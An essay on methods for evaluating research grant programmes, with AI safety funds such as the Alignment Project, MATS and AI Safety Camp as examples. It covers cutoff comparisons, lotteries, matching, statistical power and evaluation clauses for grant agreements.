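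In *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, Saygitov (2014) used a baseline of this kind to study Russian medical researchers. He compared the articles and citations of successful and rejected applicants for five years before and five years after a 2007 competition. The later figures alone could not have shown whether the grants had made researchers more productive or had gone to people who were already productive.

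Much of the baseline data for the Alignment Project probably exists already, because the UK AI Security Institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. An evaluator would want the scores from before any discussion changed them, and a list of the applicants' other funding.

The data plan should state who will collect each indicator and when. A fund could survey all shortlisted applicants once a year for five years, whether or not they received a grant. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply, so it would help to pay them. At £200 each, surveying the 41 in the Alignment Project's first round would cost £8,200 a year. The evaluator could also look up public information about those who didn't respond.

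An evaluator should report on the process within about a year, while the fund can still correct problems. An impact report has to come later, because companies may take years to adopt a method. If the fund must decide on renewals before then, the evaluator can report the early indicators and say which steps it is too early to judge.

### Comparing applicants around the cutoff

If a fund ranks its applicants and supports the top 60, the people ranked 60th and 61st are probably about equally good. Later differences between applicants just above and just below the cutoff are therefore more likely to come from the grant than differences between the best and worst applicants are. Economists call comparing applicants near the cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

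Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely explanation is that many rejected applicants found other funding. If so, the research may still have been worth paying for, but the NIH grant made little difference to whether it happened.

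Research on European Research Council (ERC) grants shows another limit of the method. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) followed people who applied between 2007 and 2013 for up to nine years. It found no statistically significant effect on the quantity or quality of research by applicants near the cutoff. But according to IZA, the institute that published the study, top-ranked winners did benefit. A comparison around the cutoff cannot detect this because it covers only applicants who were nearly rejected or nearly accepted. The evidence on top-ranked winners is weaker, since they might have pulled ahead without a grant.

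The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect'* describes an analysis of 109,624 applications to 14 funding programmes. The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring further success. Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who won a grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the original gap seems to have come from differences between the applicants.

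RoRI also found that past winners went on to receive more grants mainly because they applied more often. Reviewers did not seem to favour them. Further funding is therefore a poor indicator that a grant improved someone's research, although funders often report it.

An evaluator should follow every rejected applicant, including those who do not reapply. When the team included these people in its analysis of the same data, it found no clear difference in citations between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Some earlier research had suggested that those who narrowly missed went on to do more highly cited work, but it counted only people who applied again, and the rejected applicants among them may have been the ones already doing well.

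This method would be difficult to use on the Alignment Project. A board made the final decisions, and different funders could apply their own criteria, so there may have been no cutoff score that cleanly separated grantees from rejected applicants. The evaluator would need the ranking from before the board met and a reason for each later change. The rejected applicants had also received weeks of help from the Institute's staff. If that help improved their research, comparing them with the grantees would measure the effect of the money but miss part of the effect of the programme.

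A fund can also influence people through the prospect of a grant. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) warns that a cutoff may change how people behave on both sides of it, which a comparison at the cutoff cannot detect. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, and some of the applicants may have started thinking about alignment because money was available. To estimate that effect, an evaluator would need to compare applicants with similar researchers who never applied.

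### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, a fund accepts the strongest proposals, rejects the weakest and chooses at random among those in between. Random selection makes the winners and losers in the middle group comparable on average, including in ways nobody has measured. Times Higher Education's *Help 'near miss' researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) reports that the RoRI research prompted calls for funders to use random draws.

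With 101 shortlisted proposals, the Alignment Project could have funded 40 outright, rejected 21 and awarded 20 more grants by lottery among the remaining 40. A fund would lose little by using a lottery if its reviewers can't reliably tell the middle proposals apart. The lottery would also limit how far a company could steer borderline decisions towards topics it liked.

A lottery would not show the value of the 40 best projects, since all of them would receive money. It could also do harm if the reviewers can judge the middle group better than chance. The fund can check this by sending some proposals to a second panel. If the two panels rank them almost identically, there is less reason to draw lots.

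### Matched applicants

When a fund has no clear cutoff or lottery, an evaluator can pair each grantee with a similar applicant who received nothing. For a project on monitoring AI agents, the match might be a rejected proposal on the same subject, from a team with comparable scores, experience and computing power. The evaluator should choose the pairs before seeing how the projects turned out.

But the fund had some reason for choosing one researcher over the other. Reviewers may have noticed in an interview that one had a much better idea, without giving her a higher score. The evaluator would then credit the grant with success that she might have had anyway. Such errors can be large. In RoRI's figures, the gap between winners and losers was 11 percentage points overall but only two or three near the cutoff.

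Matching is still useful for the Alignment Project because it has many rejected applicants who can be matched with grantees. The evaluator can check a match by comparing the two groups' records from before the competition. If the future grantees were already publishing more or moving into better jobs, the groups were not comparable.

### Contribution analysis

The other methods compare groups, but some of a fund's most important effects may happen only once. If a company changes how it trains its models after reading a grantee's work, there is no identical company to compare it with. In such cases, evaluators can use contribution analysis, which tests whether the evidence fits the theory of change better than it fits other explanations.

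The evaluator begins by listing other reasons the company might have adopted the grantee's method. The company may already have been building it, a new employee may have brought the idea, or a regulator may have demanded the change. Each would leave different evidence. An internal proposal that cited the grantee's paper, followed a month later by the first working code, would support the claim that the grant mattered. A working prototype from before the grant would count heavily against it. It is better to agree on such tests before anyone opens the files, because an evaluator who already knows the answer can interpret almost any document as support for it.

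The UK Government cautions that contribution analysis provides a reasoned argument, not definitive proof, and advises against it where delivery or outcomes vary widely. Research grants vary a great deal, so an evaluator should use contribution analysis to study individual cases, not to calculate the average effect of 60 unrelated projects. Process tracing, a related method that tests a causal explanation within a single case, may fit better.

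The choice of cases also matters. If a fund with 60 projects offers its five proudest achievements for study, the evaluator may confirm all five but learn nothing about the other 55. Studying another five, chosen at random, would show how typical the successes were.

### What 60 grants can reveal

Even with a perfect lottery, the Alignment Project's first round would have been too small to reveal anything but a large average effect. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ projects, the smallest effect that an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

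2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The answer is in standard deviations, a measure of how much projects differ from one another. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 60 projects funded and 41 not,

2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/41) ≈ 0.57

If outcomes followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would put the average funded project ahead of about 72% of the unfunded ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether another team could repeat the result, the grants would have to raise the success rate from 50% to roughly 78%, which few funders could expect.

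The 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found would be too small to detect at this scale, because publication counts vary a great deal between researchers. If the standard deviation of these counts is about equal to their mean, a 7% increase is 0.07 standard deviations, and detecting it would take around 3,200 applicants in each group.

The grant decisions were not random, so an evaluator would have to rely mainly on projects near the cutoff. With 15 projects on each side, the smallest detectable effect would be about one standard deviation. The AI Safety Fund's latest round made 11 grants from just over 100 proposals, so the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.9 standard deviations even if all the rejected proposals were comparable to the funded ones. The two Russian competitions that Saygitov studied had 24 winners among 149 applicants and 22 among 41, which give about 0.6 and 0.9.

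A small fund that finds no significant difference should therefore not conclude that its grants had no effect. Suppose an evaluator of the Alignment Project estimated an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.5, so the grants could have done mild harm or considerable good. Publishing the interval would be more honest than announcing that the fund did or didn't work.

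Small funds can detect smaller effects by using baseline data or combining results. If baseline data explain half of the variation in outcomes, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.57 to about 0.40. Combining five rounds of the same size would instead reduce it to about 0.25. A single fund might have to wait years for enough rounds, but several funds could pool their results in the same way if they agreed to use the same indicators.

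It also helps to begin with effects that are likely to be large. If nearly all the funded projects went ahead but only 40% of the rejected ones did, 101 proposals would be more than enough to show the difference. An evaluator could then tell whether the money paid for additional research, even if its effect on the risk remained uncertain. For rare successes, contribution analysis is more promising than estimating an average effect.

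### Existing evaluations of AI safety programmes

Evaluations of AI safety programmes have mostly relied on participants' own accounts or public information. In 2024, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment or controlling AI systems, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the fellowship.

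Only 46% of alumni responded, so the share of all alumni working in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. People who remain in a field are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share may well be below the 78% found among respondents.

The survey also asked alumni what would have happened without the fellowship, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have existed. Someone who thought the chance of that was 5% could have answered "possibly". Even a careful answer would be a guess, since no one can observe their own career without MATS. The survey also found that 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend, which bears on value for money. One alumnus said Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If that is true, it may matter more than all the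 survey's averages, and an evaluator could investigate it through contribution analysis.

MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that enthusiastic and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the fellowship's impact. The written summary doesn't match the data in places. It gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations as 50% to just over 80%, but the cohort figures range from 83% to 100%. It also ranks connections and credentials above skills as benefits of the fellowship, although more respondents named skills (32) than a stronger CV (30) or professional connections (24).

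The data for the most recent cohort list 94% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and 100% as working at frontier AI companies. Either the categories overlap almost completely or someone misclassified the answers. This matters because a job at a frontier company could involve making AI safer or making it more powerful. An outside evaluator would probably have asked about these figures before publication.

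MATS could carry out a much stronger study with information it already has. In its summer 2026 round, about 2,200 people applied, and mentors ranked the finalists before offering around 120 places. Comparing 120 fellows with 120 people from the waiting list could detect an effect as small as about 0.36 standard deviations. Comparing only those close to the cutoff would be fairer but could detect only larger effects.

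AI Safety Camp, which brings volunteers together to work on research projects, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Arb found in preliminary results that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. The organisers cited this figure in an appeal that warned the camp would probably end without donations.

The organisers told Arb that they wanted neutral research, and Arb chose a lead evaluator with no connection to the camp, but another member of its team had taken part in early camps. One organiser accepted that readers should allow for this conflict of interest. Critics also objected that the assessment relied heavily on alumni's opinions, and that counting researchers is misleading if a few of them produce most of the valuable work. The cost figure also depends on how many of the researchers counted would have entered the field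 anyway. If half would have, the cost of each additional researcher would be twice as high.

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most independent of these evaluations and the least detailed. At a colleague's suggestion, Sempere judged 23 grants worth $803,650 from a fund that supports work on AI safety and related subjects. He named no funder for the review. He searched for public information about each grantee at least two years after the award. To save time, he largely avoided contacting the grantees.

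| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants met Sempere's expectations. He had little information on another six, which made up 36% of the money. If all six met his expectations too, the total would be 17. He first took the lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even a short final report from each grantee would have reduced this uncertainty.

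He excluded another five grants because of perceived conflicts of interest. He also kept his full assessment private, partly because a mistaken public judgement could hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk. Some of the fund's managers read it and found it useful. A fund could protect individuals by publishing results in categories, as he did, while giving the full assessment to someone with the authority to change how it awards grants.

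Neither Sempere nor MATS compared the people who received support with applicants who did not. Their work can therefore show that researchers did well after receiving support, but it gives little evidence of how many would have done well without it.

### Clauses for the grant agreement

A fund should settle the terms of its evaluation before it opens for applications. Rejected applicants never sign a grant agreement, so their consent to follow-up has to be part of the application form. Companies should accept their obligations when they contribute, while the fund can still refuse the money. The documents could include these terms:

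1. **Appointment.** A body outside the programme team appoints and pays the evaluator, who has played no part in selecting grants and receives none. The fund sets the money aside at the start. Two per cent of £27 million would be £540,000.
2. **Data rights.** The evaluator may see all applications, scores, conflicts of interest and funding decisions. Applicants agree to follow-up for five years, whether or not they receive a grant. Companies that contribute agree to provide the records needed to check any claim that they use the results.
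3. **A plan fixed in advance.** The evaluator publishes the questions, indicators, comparison and smallest detectable effect before collecting any outcome data. Later changes are possible, but the final report must list and explain them.
4. **Null results.** Every grantee publishes a short account of what worked and what didn't within a year of finishing, even without a paper. The evaluator publishes the overall findings without needing approval from the fund or its contributors.

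Another part of government could appoint the evaluator for the Alignment Project, but a university or a foreign research council might be more independent, because the project is itself a government programme. The AI Safety Fund could let its philanthropic donors choose the evaluator, excluding any with investments in the companies that contribute to the fund.

The third clause follows the UK Government's advice on pre-registration, which is meant to stop researchers from searching the data until they find a favourable result. An evaluator of 60 projects could easily do this by accident. With 20 unrelated indicators and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the 5% level.

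A fund needs some way to enforce the clause on null results. The British government already pays researchers in arrears under its standard agreement, so a fund could hold back the last 5% of each grant until the researcher has published. On an average Alignment Project grant, that would be £22,500. A delay in publishing would be reasonable if the results exposed a weakness that companies had not yet fixed.

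Companies may object to the data clause because it exposes confidential systems. The fund could limit the clause to methods a company publicly claims to have adopted, and let the evaluator inspect the records on the company's premises. A company could then avoid inspection by making no claim, but the fund would not count its use of the method as a success.

The Alignment Project has already awarded its first 60 grants, so it would need the researchers' agreement to add most of these terms. It could still preserve the original scores, record what each company was doing before the first results appeared, and ask all 101 shortlisted applicants for permission to track them over time.
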